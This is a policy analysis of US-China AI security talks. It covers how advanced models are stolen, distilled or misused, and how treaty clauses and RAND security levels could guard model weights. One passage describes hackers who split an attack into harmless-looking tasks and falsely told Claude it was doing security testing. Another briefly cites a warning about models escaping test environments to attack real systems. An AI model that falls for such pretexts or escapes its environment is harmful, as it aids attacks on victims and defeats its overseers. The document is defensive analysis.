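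China may soon have stronger rules for *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. It has begun drafting a mandatory national safety standard for them, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. Each company still mostly decides for itself whether to release its models' weights. DeepSeek's own policy of 3 December allows it to withhold the weights of a risky model, according to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026).

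### One clause, two sets of duties

The two governments often use the same terms when discussing AI, but the Chinese terms have broader meanings. The word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". In her March essay, Xiao complains about the American and British shift from "safety" to "security". Because *anquan* covers both, she has to call the latter *anquanhua*, roughly "turning something into a security issue".

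| Term | What American officials mostly mean | What Chinese texts can also include |
|---|---|---|
| Secure | Thieves and hackers can't get at the model | Lawful content, political stability and a steady supply of chips |
| Controllable | People can supervise the model and stop it | Independence from foreign technology |
| Malicious use | Criminals or terrorists use a model for hacking or weapons | Spreading disinformation or trying to split the country |

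The wider meaning of "controllable" comes from *zizhu kekong* ("independent and controllable"), a common phrase in Chinese technology policy. The article on People's Daily Online uses the phrase to urge state companies to prefer Chinese AI tools. The political meaning of security appears in Framework 3.0. OhmyNews's *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a South Korean analysis, reports that the framework treats illegal information and threats to ideology as AI risks, and that its principles for trustworthy AI include respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides.

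Even the term "non-state actor" is ambiguous. Li Qiang, a contributor to the Tsinghua collection (not the premier), uses it for companies, universities and charities as well as terrorists. He lists their use of AI to split a country as one of the dangers. This is his own definition, but it shows how broadly the term can be interpreted.

Suppose the two governments signed this sentence:

> Each side will keep advanced AI models secure and controllable, and will prevent their malicious use by non-state actors.

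Washington could read a commitment to keep advanced models out of the wrong hands as a duty to make companies guard their model weights, screen customers and report thefts. Beijing could say it already complies, because its providers file their services with regulators, filter illegal content and close criminals' accounts.

The first dispute might begin if a Chinese company published the weights of a model very good at hacking. Washington would say that China had given the model to every gang in the world. Beijing could reply that the company had broken no binding rule and that American policy also encourages open models. The next dispute might involve exiles in Virginia using an American model to write leaflets supporting Tibetan independence. Beijing could call that malicious use by a non-state actor, but an American court would almost certainly rule that the leaflets are protected speech.

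Each government has also treated the other as a source of the problem. At the Geneva talks in 2024, the American side raised China's misuse of AI, which according to Geopolitechs probably meant surveillance, disinformation and human rights. TC260 accuses countries that impose export controls of "maliciously" blocking the supply chain. Adding "by non-state actors" to the clause would keep these complaints out only if the two sides also agreed on who the non-state actors were. Xiao's suggestion of a shared vocabulary may therefore be the most useful item on her list.

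### Does Beijing gain from talking alone?

American critics suspect that China wants the meetings more than any result. Fudan's analysis reports their argument that Beijing is using the talks to gain time to catch up, and some statements by Chinese experts make the critics sound plausible. The analysis calls regular contact a meaningful achievement in itself, and Zhou said, "As long as China and the US are talking, that's a good thing." A dialogue also confirms China's status as one of the world's two AI powers without Beijing having to give anything up.

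The foreign ministry describes the dialogue as part of a stable relationship with Washington, so the talks have value to Beijing even if they achieve little on AI. Geopolitechs compares the 2024 Geneva meeting to earlier climate talks, which also served to steady relations.

The talks haven't done much to delay US chip controls, which Washington tightened in November. But Chinese officials also have their own reasons to fear AI-assisted attacks. In September, Chen Yixin, the state security minister, wrote that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could pose serious risks to China's critical infrastructure, according to Outlook India. Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, had warned on 1 September about models that escape their test environments and attack real systems. These warnings went to domestic as well as foreign audiences, and they are consistent with the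 work on agent rules that China began before the September talks.

But it's unclear from Chen's warning what he wants done. A protocol against criminals won't reassure him if he fears that the American government will use Mythos against China. If he instead fears that criminals will get hold of the model, China has a strong interest in Anthropic guarding its weights well, even if that also keeps out China's own spies.

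The claim that Beijing only wants to talk is therefore too strong, though it probably wants the talks to continue even if they produce little. Sun's practical list is a fair test of the claim, because a government that wanted only meetings could put off naming a responsible department or deciding which incidents require a warning. Each decision would give Washington something to hold it to. By early December, neither government had publicly named a department or said which incidents require a warning, so Washington has done no better than Beijing on this test.

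## Who obtains advanced models without permission, and how

When Bessent announced the protocol in May, he treated criminals and terrorists as a danger to both countries. They probably are, but most public accusations about taking advanced American AI without permission concern Chinese companies or the Chinese state. A protocol limited to non-state actors might miss those cases, and one that covered them would require Beijing to act against its own companies and spies.

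No company, court or government appears to have confirmed a theft of an advanced model's weights in 2025 or 2026. A theft may still have gone undetected or unreported, since a careful thief leaves few traces and no federal law specifically requires an American company to report the loss. The public cases from these two years involve other things, such as source code, a model's answers, or chips.

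### The dangers both countries face

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since 2019, and some of its members have written essays on whether the two countries could work together against non-state actors. In the main essay of *AI risks from non-state actors*, Chan lists seven activities that AI could help these actors with: cyberattacks, deepfakes, phishing, biological and chemical weapons, gathering data on targets, planning attacks, and building weapons that find their own targets. Chan doesn't rank them, but he finds biological weapons particularly worrying. A model without good safeguards could guide an untrained person through getting the materials and making a pathogen, and could also help with spreading it, which is otherwise one of the hardest steps.

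Chan proposes that the US and China agree on what their models must refuse to help with, so that criminals can't pick the less careful country's model. He also wants them to share information about people who have tried to misuse models, including examples of their requests and possibly their identities. His third proposal is a hotline, partly because an attacker could make an attack on one country look as if it came from the other.

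Qi Haotian, one of two Chinese contributors, broadly agrees but sets three conditions. Cooperation should deal with specific dangerous uses and stay out of politics, it should advance in small steps, and it should not hinder economic development. The third condition will be the hardest for Washington to accept, because Qi opposes "broad limitations on capability diffusion", which fairly describes American chip controls.

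The other Chinese contributor, Zheng Lefeng, compares the problem to keeping nuclear weapons from terrorists, which governments did by guarding the materials and taking responsibility for companies and people on their territory. Zheng thinks this approach can't simply carry over to AI, which is cheap, easy to copy and already in private hands worldwide. He would still restrict non-state actors' access to the most dangerous abilities and to "enabling inputs", which could well include chips. O'Hanlon, an American contributor, doubts any of this will be enough while the major powers use advanced technology against each other.

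These replies and the collection Tsinghua published on the same subject in March are the closest thing to a Chinese counterpart study. All of them support the idea of a common interest. But most of Chan's seven dangers require only a model that anyone can use for a few hundred dollars, and he says very little about who steals models or how.

### Breaking into a developer's network

A hacker who gets far enough into a developer's network could copy all of a model's weights. To use them, the hacker would still need enough chips and someone who knows how to run a large model. A gang could also make money without running the model, by selling the weights or demanding a ransom not to publish them.

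The size of a model's weights helps the defender because large files take longer to steal. A model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte at one byte per weight. Sending that over a 100-megabit-per-second connection takes about 22 hours. If the developer limits outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to one megabit per second, the transfer takes about three months. RAND warned in a report on protecting weights that if AI advances rapidly, adequate security will need investment well before the danger arrives.

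In the best-known break-in at an AI company, a hacker got into an internal OpenAI forum in early 2023 and took details of the company's technology from employees' discussions, the New York Times reported the following year. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. OpenAI didn't tell the FBI, because its executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. If they were right, this was a theft by a non-state actor, and neither the US nor the Chinese government would have heard about it from the company.

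More recent reports mostly concern China. Infosecurity Magazine's *How AI Is Transforming China’s Nation-State Hacking Operations* describes Chinese hackers targeting private AI research and models. Google reported in September 2026 that their targets also included organisations that use AI but don't develop it, in fields such as health care and the media. Proofpoint, a security company, found that a China-aligned group had been trying since at least April 2025 to steal the passwords of AI policy specialists at American think tanks, universities and law firms. Those specialists don't have model weights, so the hackers were probably looking for information on American plans.

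### Insiders

An employee is already past many of the defences that a hacker has to break through. The main court case of this kind involves Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer who copied more than 2,000 pages of the company's secrets to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* says the pages described Google's AI chips and network cards, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together, but it doesn't mention any model weights.

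Ding secretly started a company in China while still working at Google, and told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Building it would have required a lot of money, many engineers and a supply of chips, far more than someone who stole a finished model's weights would need.

Prosecutors alleged in the first indictment that Ding pasted the contents of files into the Notes app on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them, which helped him avoid immediate detection. They also said he had an intern scan his badge while he was in China, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. These tricks are simple and would work less well with model weights because the files are so large. A company can also require two people to approve any copy of the weights, or store the weights on machines from which no single employee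 can remove them.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires that the thief knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence and upheld the others, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The timing seems to have mattered, because the judge considered what Ding knew or intended while he was copying the files, months before he applied to a Chinese government programme for attracting talent in late 2023.

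Chhabria called the theft "systematic" and "brazen", and on 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that this exceeded the standard range of zero to six months. In October, the US sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). He is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

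The courts have found that Ding stole from Google, but not that he knowingly did it for Beijing. He would count as a non-state actor under a protocol covering such actors, although prosecutors added charges in February 2025 that accused him of stealing to benefit China's government.

### Leaks from people who had permission

The clearest cases of leaked model weights are a few years old. In February 2023, Meta began giving the weights of its model LLaMA to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted a link to them on the message board 4chan. In January 2024, weights from the French company Mistral appeared online. Its chief executive said an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked an older model.

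Anyone who downloads a leaked copy gets the whole model and needs only the chips to run it. LLaMA came in several sizes, and hobbyists were soon running the smallest on ordinary computers. A leak like this favours neither government, since criminals in Ohio and Chengdu can download the same file.

The leaked copy of Mistral's model carried a *watermark*, a hidden mark that can help a developer identify which customer had the copy. This may deter customers from leaking a model, but it doesn't help retrieve a leaked copy. Giving customers access through the developer's own computers, without ever sending them the weights, is safer. A careless customer can still share a password, but the developer can cancel it.

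Developers also expose code and models by mistake. Anthropic accidentally exposed nearly 2,000 files of source code for about three hours this year, according to *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI*, an article on the investment site Value The Markets. The article also reports that some OpenAI customers briefly found unreleased models in a menu and tried them. Neither incident is reported to have exposed any weights, although source code can help hackers find weaknesses.

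### Distillation through false and resold accounts

The largest numbers come from distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. The developer can also have the stronger model grade the weaker one's work and use the grades in training.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models. It says they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours.

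DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were less than 1% of the total. The company used about 800,000 examples in 2025 to distil its own R1 model into smaller ones, so 150,000 could be useful but would not be enough to copy Claude. A distiller also needs chips, engineers and a reasonably good model to start from. Few criminal gangs have all of these, and a gang that did could download an open-weight model instead.

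Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. The companies got access through resellers, which run large networks of accounts and replace any that Anthropic closes. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with requests from unrelated customers.

Each account in the three campaigns made about 670 exchanges on average, which a busy programmer might make in a few weeks. A company that looks at one account at a time will therefore miss most of this activity. Anthropic looked for groups of accounts that shared payment methods, sent requests at the same time or repeated nearly identical questions. It has also tightened identity checks on accounts for students, security researchers and start-ups, and shares signs of distillation with other developers.

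No court has examined these accusations. Anthropic says it traced the accounts with high confidence, in some cases to particular employees, but it hasn't published the underlying records. It also used the report to argue for export controls, which would hurt the companies it was accusing. The three companies do not appear to have published detailed replies. Lichtenberg (2026) places the accusation in a long dispute over what counts as fraud and what is standard industry practice. Anthropic accepts that distillation is a legitimate method and objects mainly to the false accounts and to competitors using distillation to copy Claude.

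The US government has since made similar accusations. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the Kratsios memo also accused the distillers of tricking models into revealing proprietary information. China's embassy called the claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. On 8 September, three American security agencies named the same three companies plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. MeriTalk reports that the agencies count millions of interactions with models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI since at least late 2024.

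The agencies think the companies probably acted with the Chinese government's awareness, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). CyberScoop reports that the agencies also infer from the scale of the campaigns that distillation is a critical part of China's industrial policy. That inference seems weak, because six competing companies could reach the same scale without any instructions, and the government could have known about the campaigns without ordering them.

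The two governments may do better to discuss the resellers than the distillers. MacCarthy says the Chinese authorities tolerate researchers and company experts using resellers to reach American models. A criminal could buy the same kind of account, and neither the American developer nor the Chinese police would know who was using it. Beijing has its own reason to act, since it recently told users to avoid Anthropic's models because of alleged American surveillance.

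### Misusing an ordinary account

A criminal can get help from an advanced model without stealing or copying it, by opening an account and lying about what he is doing. He can keep using the model until the company notices, and he needs only some targets and enough skill to direct the work.

In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and then threatened to publish it, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. Three months later, the company reported a campaign by a group it called GTG-1002, which it believed with high confidence was working for the Chinese state.

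GTG-1002 targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers divided the attack into small tasks that looked harmless and told Claude it was helping a security company test defences. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. Only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded, and some of the passwords Claude reported finding did not work.

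Both groups used the same product and needed no access to the model's weights. The company could close their accounts and warn the victims. Anthropic attributed GTG-1002 to China based on its own judgement, which no court has tested. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea have used advanced AI agents in their attacks.

Chan's idea of sharing information about dangerous users best fits account misuse. American officials could tell China how the extortionist worked, and China could look for similar people using Chinese models. But if Anthropic is right, telling China how the company caught GTG-1002 would help the same hackers avoid detection next time. The exchange would have to start with cases in which both sides are fairly sure the users are ordinary criminals.

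### Diverted chips

A buyer of smuggled chips gets computing power but still needs a data centre, electricity, and either a model's weights or the people and data to train a new model. The quantities smuggled are far larger than a gang would want. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), an opinion article, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that smugglers brought the equivalent of about 660,000 H100 chips into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI computing power. The article also puts the shipments of Nvidia chips that Megaspeed facilitated at $7.5 billion or more, well above the $4.8 billion in earlier reports.

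The US Justice Department is investigating whether Megaspeed's chips reached China. The company denies diverting chips, and no charges are publicly known. Mint's *Behind the Nvidia affair sits a vast Chinese spying machine* reports that American officials suspect Alice Huang, Megaspeed's chief executive, worked with Chinese intelligence, but that Nvidia's board said it had no reason to believe national security was compromised. Jensen Huang, who has since returned as head of Nvidia, said in remarks prepared for Congress that he had not believed Alice Huang was a spy.

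The usual safeguard is an export licence, backed by checks on who owns the buyer and where the chips end up. These controls do little against gangs, which can probably rent the few chips they need. The Chinese government also has little reason to stop smugglers who supply Chinese companies with chips they can't buy openly.

### Hackers who might be working for a state

A *proxy* is a private person or company that acts for a government, which can then deny any involvement. A hacker may work both for a government and for himself. In March 2025, American prosecutors charged employees of i-Soon, a Chinese hacking company, with breaking into email accounts on the orders of state agencies. They alleged that i-Soon also stole data on its own initiative and then looked for an agency to buy it. A hacker could likewise steal model weights on his own initiative and then sell them to a government.

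AI tools make it harder to tell who is behind an attack. Hindustan Times' *China-linked hackers likely breached US agencies like FBI and CIA, using AI* reports that a Chinese engineer released a free AI hacking tool called Artex this summer for defensive use, but hackers adapted it for attacks. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 Artex control panels exposed on the internet, and the FBI warned that some intruders using the tool had gained high-level access in under three hours.

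American officials told the New York Times that hackers linked to China had probably used Artex against systems connected to the FBI and the Agriculture Department. But Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* points out that the FBI's public alert did not blame China or connect the tool to those break-ins. Microsoft has seen a China-aligned group use Artex against hundreds of organisations, but that doesn't prove the group attacked the American agencies. China denies involvement. Trump responded, "We spy on China, they spy on us".

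Artex has so many users that finding it on a victim's network does little to identify the attacker. If a protocol applied only to non-state actors, each government would have to decide who the hacker worked for before it knew whether the protocol applied. Washington would tend to regard the hacker as a spy, while Beijing would tend to regard the hacker as a criminal or deny that the hacker was Chinese. It would be easier to define forbidden acts, such as selling stolen model weights or running a network of false accounts, and have each government stop anyone who commits them on its territory.

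Leaks and misused accounts are the routes that most clearly threaten both governments. In the public cases, distillation and chip smuggling mainly benefit Chinese companies. Break-ins and insiders are the hardest to classify because they could serve either a gang or a state.

| Route | Used by criminals or terrorists | Used by or for a state or its companies | Where the line blurs |
|---|---|---|---|
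| Intrusion | The OpenAI hacker of 2023 was probably a private individual | Security companies report Chinese hackers seeking AI research and models | A contractor can steal first and find a government buyer later |
| Insiders | An employee could sell weights to a gang, though no such case is public | Ding stole for his own business in China; the judge found too little evidence that he knew or intended it would benefit Beijing | A start-up may want both private profit and state support |
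| Leaks by permitted holders | Anyone can download the copy, as with LLaMA | Spies and companies can download it too | Nobody can tell who has kept a copy |
| Distillation | Unlikely, because it takes a good model, chips and engineers | US agencies accuse six Chinese companies; no court has ruled | The government may know about it without directing it |
| Misuse of an account | The extortion of at least 17 organisations | GTG-1002, according to Anthropic | Both can use the same resellers and tell the model the same lies |
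| Diverted chips | Little need, since a gang can rent | Alleged in the Megaspeed case; no charges are publicly known | Private smugglers supply companies that the state supports |

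## How duties against theft and diversion could be written

A government can promise to make companies guard their advanced models properly, but it can't promise that nobody will ever steal one. Even the first promise requires both governments to agree on what "properly" means. Suppose they had agreed only to "keep advanced models secure", and a gang guessed an employee's password and copied a Chinese company's newest model. Washington would call the theft a violation. Beijing could answer that the model wasn't advanced, that the company was at fault rather than the state, or that the password had met Chinese rules.

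A usable clause would settle these arguments beforehand. The drafters have to choose which models it covers, who must protect them, how well, and against which attackers. They also have to decide what counts as a breach of the agreement and what follows one. A theft from a company wouldn't necessarily be a breach, because a skilled thief may get past good defences. It would be fairer to make each government answerable for setting and enforcing a security standard. A government would then breach the agreement if it let companies ignore the standard, even if nothing had been stolen.

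When one side breaks a treaty, the usual remedy is to release the other side from its duty, but that makes little sense for security. If China stopped making its companies guard their models, American companies would still need to guard theirs. Washington would have to withhold something else that China valued, such as the exchange of testing methods. Most of the enforcement would have to happen inside each country anyway. RAND studied security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and identified four things that get companies to comply: capable institutions, clear requirements, checks, and enforcement. The two governments can write the requirements together, but each needs its own institutions to make companies follow them.

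### Which models the clause covers

The easiest threshold to set is the amount of computing used in training, because a developer knows it roughly before training starts. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations needs extra safeguards, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Both thresholds would exclude DeepSeek-R1. The MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ would cover it, but as chips get cheaper, a limit that low will cover more harmless models. Distillation is another problem, because it can give a small model dangerous abilities with far less computing.

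The clause could instead cover any model that does well on a test of dangerous abilities, such as helping an amateur make a pathogen. This is closer to what the two governments care about, but nobody can test the finished model until training ends, and a thief can copy the weights before then. Companies that want to avoid the duty would also have a reason to test less thoroughly.

A clause could get around the second problem by requiring every developer to treat a model as dangerous unless the developer can show that it is not. Anthropic's policy had this rule when the company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that Anthropic had not yet determined whether the model needed stronger protection, but applied it anyway.

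A third approach is to base duties on the developer's size. California reserves its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This spares start-ups, which may lack the staff that good security requires. RAND's benchmark for stopping criminal gangs includes a security team of at least two dozen people, and its benchmark for stopping ordinary state hacking includes about 100. But a revenue threshold would miss a rich laboratory without customers, and a model can leak from someone other than the developer, as when a customer's employee leaked Mistral's weights in 2024.

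The duty would probably work best if it combined a computing limit with testing. Any model above the limit would be covered from the start of training, but could be exempted later if tests showed it was safe. Smaller models could be added if tests found them dangerous. A company's size would affect only how long it had to comply. The duty would apply to anyone who held the weights, including customers and data centres. It would also have to cover altered copies, or a holder could retrain the model slightly and claim that it was a different one. Models held by armed forces and spy agencies would almost certainly be exempt, because neither government would agree to discuss them.

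### The five security levels

Most discussions of how well to protect a model use a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, which RAND published in 2024. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights. Many are ordinary, such as tricking an employee into giving up a password, attacking outdated software, or finding a forgotten copy on a badly protected server. Rarer methods include placing a spy among the job applicants, tampering with equipment before the company buys it, and picking up the faint radio signals that computers give off. Near the end of the list are armed break-ins and military takeover.

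RAND sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and asked experts to score, from 1 to 5, how feasible each of 38 attacks was for each class. Eight of the attacks are likely out of reach for criminals but feasible for the strongest states. Measures against an attack generally start at the lowest security level where the attacker scores above 1, and every higher level includes them too.

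| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encrypt the weights; limit and log access; require a second proof of identity at login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Keep weights on servers and off laptops; search for stray copies; have outsiders test the defences |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, well-funded terrorists, corporate spies and disgruntled employees | Keep a few central copies; let staff use the weights without being able to read them out; screen employees |
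| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading state hackers | Separate the weights physically; limit outgoing data in hardware; keep weights encrypted while in use, where chips allow it |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Cut the network off from the outside world; protect it like Top Secret material; keep eight independent layers of defence |

SL3 is the level that fits the aim Bessent announced in May, since the attackers it is meant to stop are almost all non-state actors. The two higher levels are meant to stop states, which for the United States and China means above all each other. The US and Chinese governments both have good reasons to want SL5 for their own companies, but neither needs a promise from the other to start working toward it.

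A clause can't simply require "SL3", though, because RAND says its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and that a company might reach the same protection with different measures. The experts also agreed much less about the higher security levels than the lower ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states.

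The levels may also offer less protection over time. Nevo warns in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers with few resources. A gang in 2028 might carry out attacks that only a government could in 2024, and a company following the 2024 list would no longer be safe from it. The clause should therefore name the attackers that companies must guard against and have specialists revise the measures every year or so.

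RAND assumes that the spies come from abroad and work in secret. It warns that a company will find it much harder to protect its weights if its own country's intelligence services habitually use state power against organisations at home. RAND doesn't name any countries, but the warning matters particularly for an agreement with China, because many Americans will doubt that a Chinese company could refuse the Ministry of State Security. That doubt doesn't defeat a clause about criminals, because the ministry doesn't want criminals to have the model either.

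### What developers do now

In May 2025, some developers still sometimes kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, according to *Security*, a talk by a leader of the SL5 Task Force. A company that does this falls short of SL2. The speaker expected developers to scale back the practice and keep weights inside data centres.

That same month, Anthropic said it had adopted more than 100 security controls, mainly against skilled non-state attackers. Two people now had to approve access to the weights, and work computers would run only approved software. This sounds close to SL3, but Anthropic's policy excluded some insiders. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the policy's list of attackers, which includes criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate spies and the company's own employees, but not "sophisticated or state-compromised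 insiders". If a gang paid a senior engineer to copy the weights, RAND's SL3 should stop him, but Anthropic could perhaps have said he was too sophisticated for its policy to cover. The clause would need to say whether it covers bribed experts.

Anthropic replaced this policy in February 2026, so it only shows what one company was willing to promise in 2025. Outsiders have had to take most such promises on trust. The system cards that companies publish with new models usually contain far more about what the model can do than about how the company stores it.

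Work on the fifth level, SL5, is still at an early stage. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit, has drafted a standard that credits security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, among others. In that draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. They want companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. This first draft mostly covers measures that take years to arrange, such as secure buildings and chips with better built-in protection. They note that makers of today's AI chips don't claim to protect them against physical tampering. They also doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough without the government's help.

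American officials are working on standards too. In July 2026, NIST, the US standards institute, issued a draft called *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026). *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, describes the draft as a study of threats and gaps with basic recommendations. A NIST workshop agenda from that month (2026) listed talks on an SL3 standard from RAND, the SL5 draft, and a framework from CAISI, the government's testing centre. If the SL3 standard is good, the two governments could start from it, although Beijing would probably want its own standards committee to write the Chinese version.

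Everything above concerns model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* has since extended RAND's security levels to research secrets, and it lists 44 ways to steal them. These secrets are harder to protect than weights because they are spread across documents, code and people's heads, and an engineer can give some of them away in a short conversation. A clause limited to weights would not have covered Linwei Ding, who took technical documents from Google. Still, it seems sensible to start with weights, because a duty to guard know-how would affect every researcher who changes jobs, and a gang gets far less from a training method than from a finished model.

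### How long it takes to copy a terabyte

The model in the earlier example has a trillion one-byte weights, which fill a terabyte, or eight trillion bits. A thief would need about 2.2 hours to copy them over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If the company limits outgoing traffic to one megabyte per second, copying them would take about 11.6 days.

The limit gives the security staff 11 days to notice an unusual flow of data and cut it off, but a thief whom nobody notices still gets the model. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had introduced a preliminary version of this control. It hoped eventually to set the limits so low that a thief would find it very hard to get the weights out undetected, even after breaking into much of the company's network.

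The thief can also make the copy smaller. Developers often round each weight to four bits so that a model runs on cheaper machines, and it still works fairly well. That would halve our example to 500 gigabytes, which would take 5.8 days to copy at a megabyte a second. Many large models also consist of separate parts, and RAND thinks a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous abilities. It advises companies to assume that a useful copy is at most a tenth of the full size. In our example, that is 100 gigabytes, which would take about 28 hours at a megabyte a second or 13 minutes at a gigabit a second.

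The limit should therefore depend on the size of the smallest useful copy and apply to the company as a whole. RAND suggests each approved researcher might be allowed to take out one gigabyte a month, with no more than, say, 50 such accounts. A single dishonest researcher would need more than 40 years to remove a 500-gigabyte copy. A hacker who controlled all 50 accounts could remove it in ten months, or the 100-gigabyte copy in two months.

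Companies will resist strict limits because their models also have to answer customers. For SL4, RAND suggests limiting all data leaving a protected system to something like 5% of the size of the weights a year. For our model that is 50 gigabytes, or about 1,600 bytes a second. Models write in *tokens*, pieces of words that average around four bytes, so the system could send out only about 400 tokens a second, enough for perhaps a dozen people at once. This may be why RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. A clause could treat answers to customers separately, as long as they leave through a simple device that can't pass on anything else. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* adds that some monitoring methods from ordinary office networks may not work at all on the amount of data moving through an AI data centre.

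None of this helps against someone who carries the weights out on a portable drive. Such a drive can hold a terabyte, and a fast one can copy that much in about 20 minutes without sending anything over the company's network. Under RAND's higher security levels, companies would seal the USB ports and ban phones and other devices near the machines.

Yet companies also have legitimate reasons to move whole copies of a model, for instance when they open a new data centre. Thiergart and colleagues would require encrypted drives for any transfer above the limit, though they admit this might make it impossible to train one model across several distant sites. To protect the drives, a clause could require the company to have two people approve each trip and to send the key separately, since a stolen drive is useless without it.

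### Duties on customers, resellers and hosts

Rules against diversion would bar people who have permission to use a model from passing it to certain recipients, so Washington and Beijing would first have to agree on who those recipients are. Washington would like to include many Chinese companies, but Beijing will not accept that. The two governments could start with the people and groups on the UN Security Council's terrorism sanctions list, which they must both already enforce, and add anyone who has used a model to commit a serious crime.

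Checks on customers should depend on what the customer gets. A person asking a chatbot for help with homework doesn't need to show a passport. Screening everyone's requests would catch more misuse than checking passports, since a criminal could use a stolen one. If a company sends millions of requests a month, the developer should know its legal name, its owners and roughly what it is doing. The strictest checks should apply to customers who receive the model's weights, because the developer can't cut off access to a copy as it can with an account.

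Customers can avoid these checks by buying through resellers, as they did in the distillation cases. A clause could allow resale only by companies that check their customers as carefully as the developer would, keep the records, and hand them over after a serious crime. Each government would close unlicensed resellers in its own territory. Beijing would give up more, since Chinese researchers use those resellers to access American models.

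A clause could also require every holder to keep a register of where each copy is, who is responsible for it, and when it was destroyed. RAND's SL3 already comes close to this: no more than 20 people can make a full copy, and several people, including a senior executive, must approve each copy. A thief's copy wouldn't appear in the register, but investigators would know which legitimate copies to examine first. A watermark in each customer's copy might also show who leaked it.

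Cloud companies need two duties because they may be storing a model for its developer or renting chips to a stranger. When a company stores a model, the clause could require it to protect the weights to the same standard as the developer. Under RAND's security level 3 (SL3), the weights would be kept on machines that no other customer uses, and RAND suspects that a standard cloud service couldn't meet SL4.

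In the second case, Washington would like the host to notice if a customer is running a stolen model. But one of the best protections against theft encrypts the weights everywhere except inside the chip, so even the host can't read them. A criminal could rent the same chips and use this encryption to hide a stolen model. The host can still check who is paying, who owns the customer and how many chips it uses. The American rule of November already requires some of these checks for large Chinese customers, but it wouldn't cover a gang renting a few chips.

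Finally, each holder would have to report a loss. A customer or host would tell the developer, and the developer would tell its government, which could then use the incident channel. RAND includes reporting severe breaches to law enforcement as early as SL2, so this duty would not be unusual for a well-run company.

### Two precedents from weapons law

The United States and China accepted duties of this kind in April 2004, when both voted for United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540, which the Council adopted. According to Ahlström's *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540*, governments paid little attention to terrorists seeking weapons of mass destruction before the attacks of 11 September 2001, even though a Japanese sect had released nerve gas in Tokyo in 1995.

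The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* requires every state not to help non-state actors obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to ban such actors from making, buying or using them. States must also "account for and secure" related materials, protect them physically and police their borders. Chatham House (a British think tank) adds that states must maintain export controls and penalize people who break them.

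All these measures have to be "appropriate" and "effective", and the Council left each state to decide what those words mean. The United States could use detailed regulations and private guards, while China could use state companies and the police. The Council set up a committee to monitor progress but set no penalty for states that fall short. A resolution modelled on this one could require every country to keep covered models from non-state actors. This would suit Beijing's preference for the UN, and a Council decision would also bind countries outside the US-China talks.

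Resolution 1540 also defines a non-state actor as a person or group not acting under a state's lawful authority, which could help classify proxies and part-time spies. Under this definition, a hacker who steals a model on his own initiative would be a non-state actor at the time of the theft, even if he later sells the model to a ministry.

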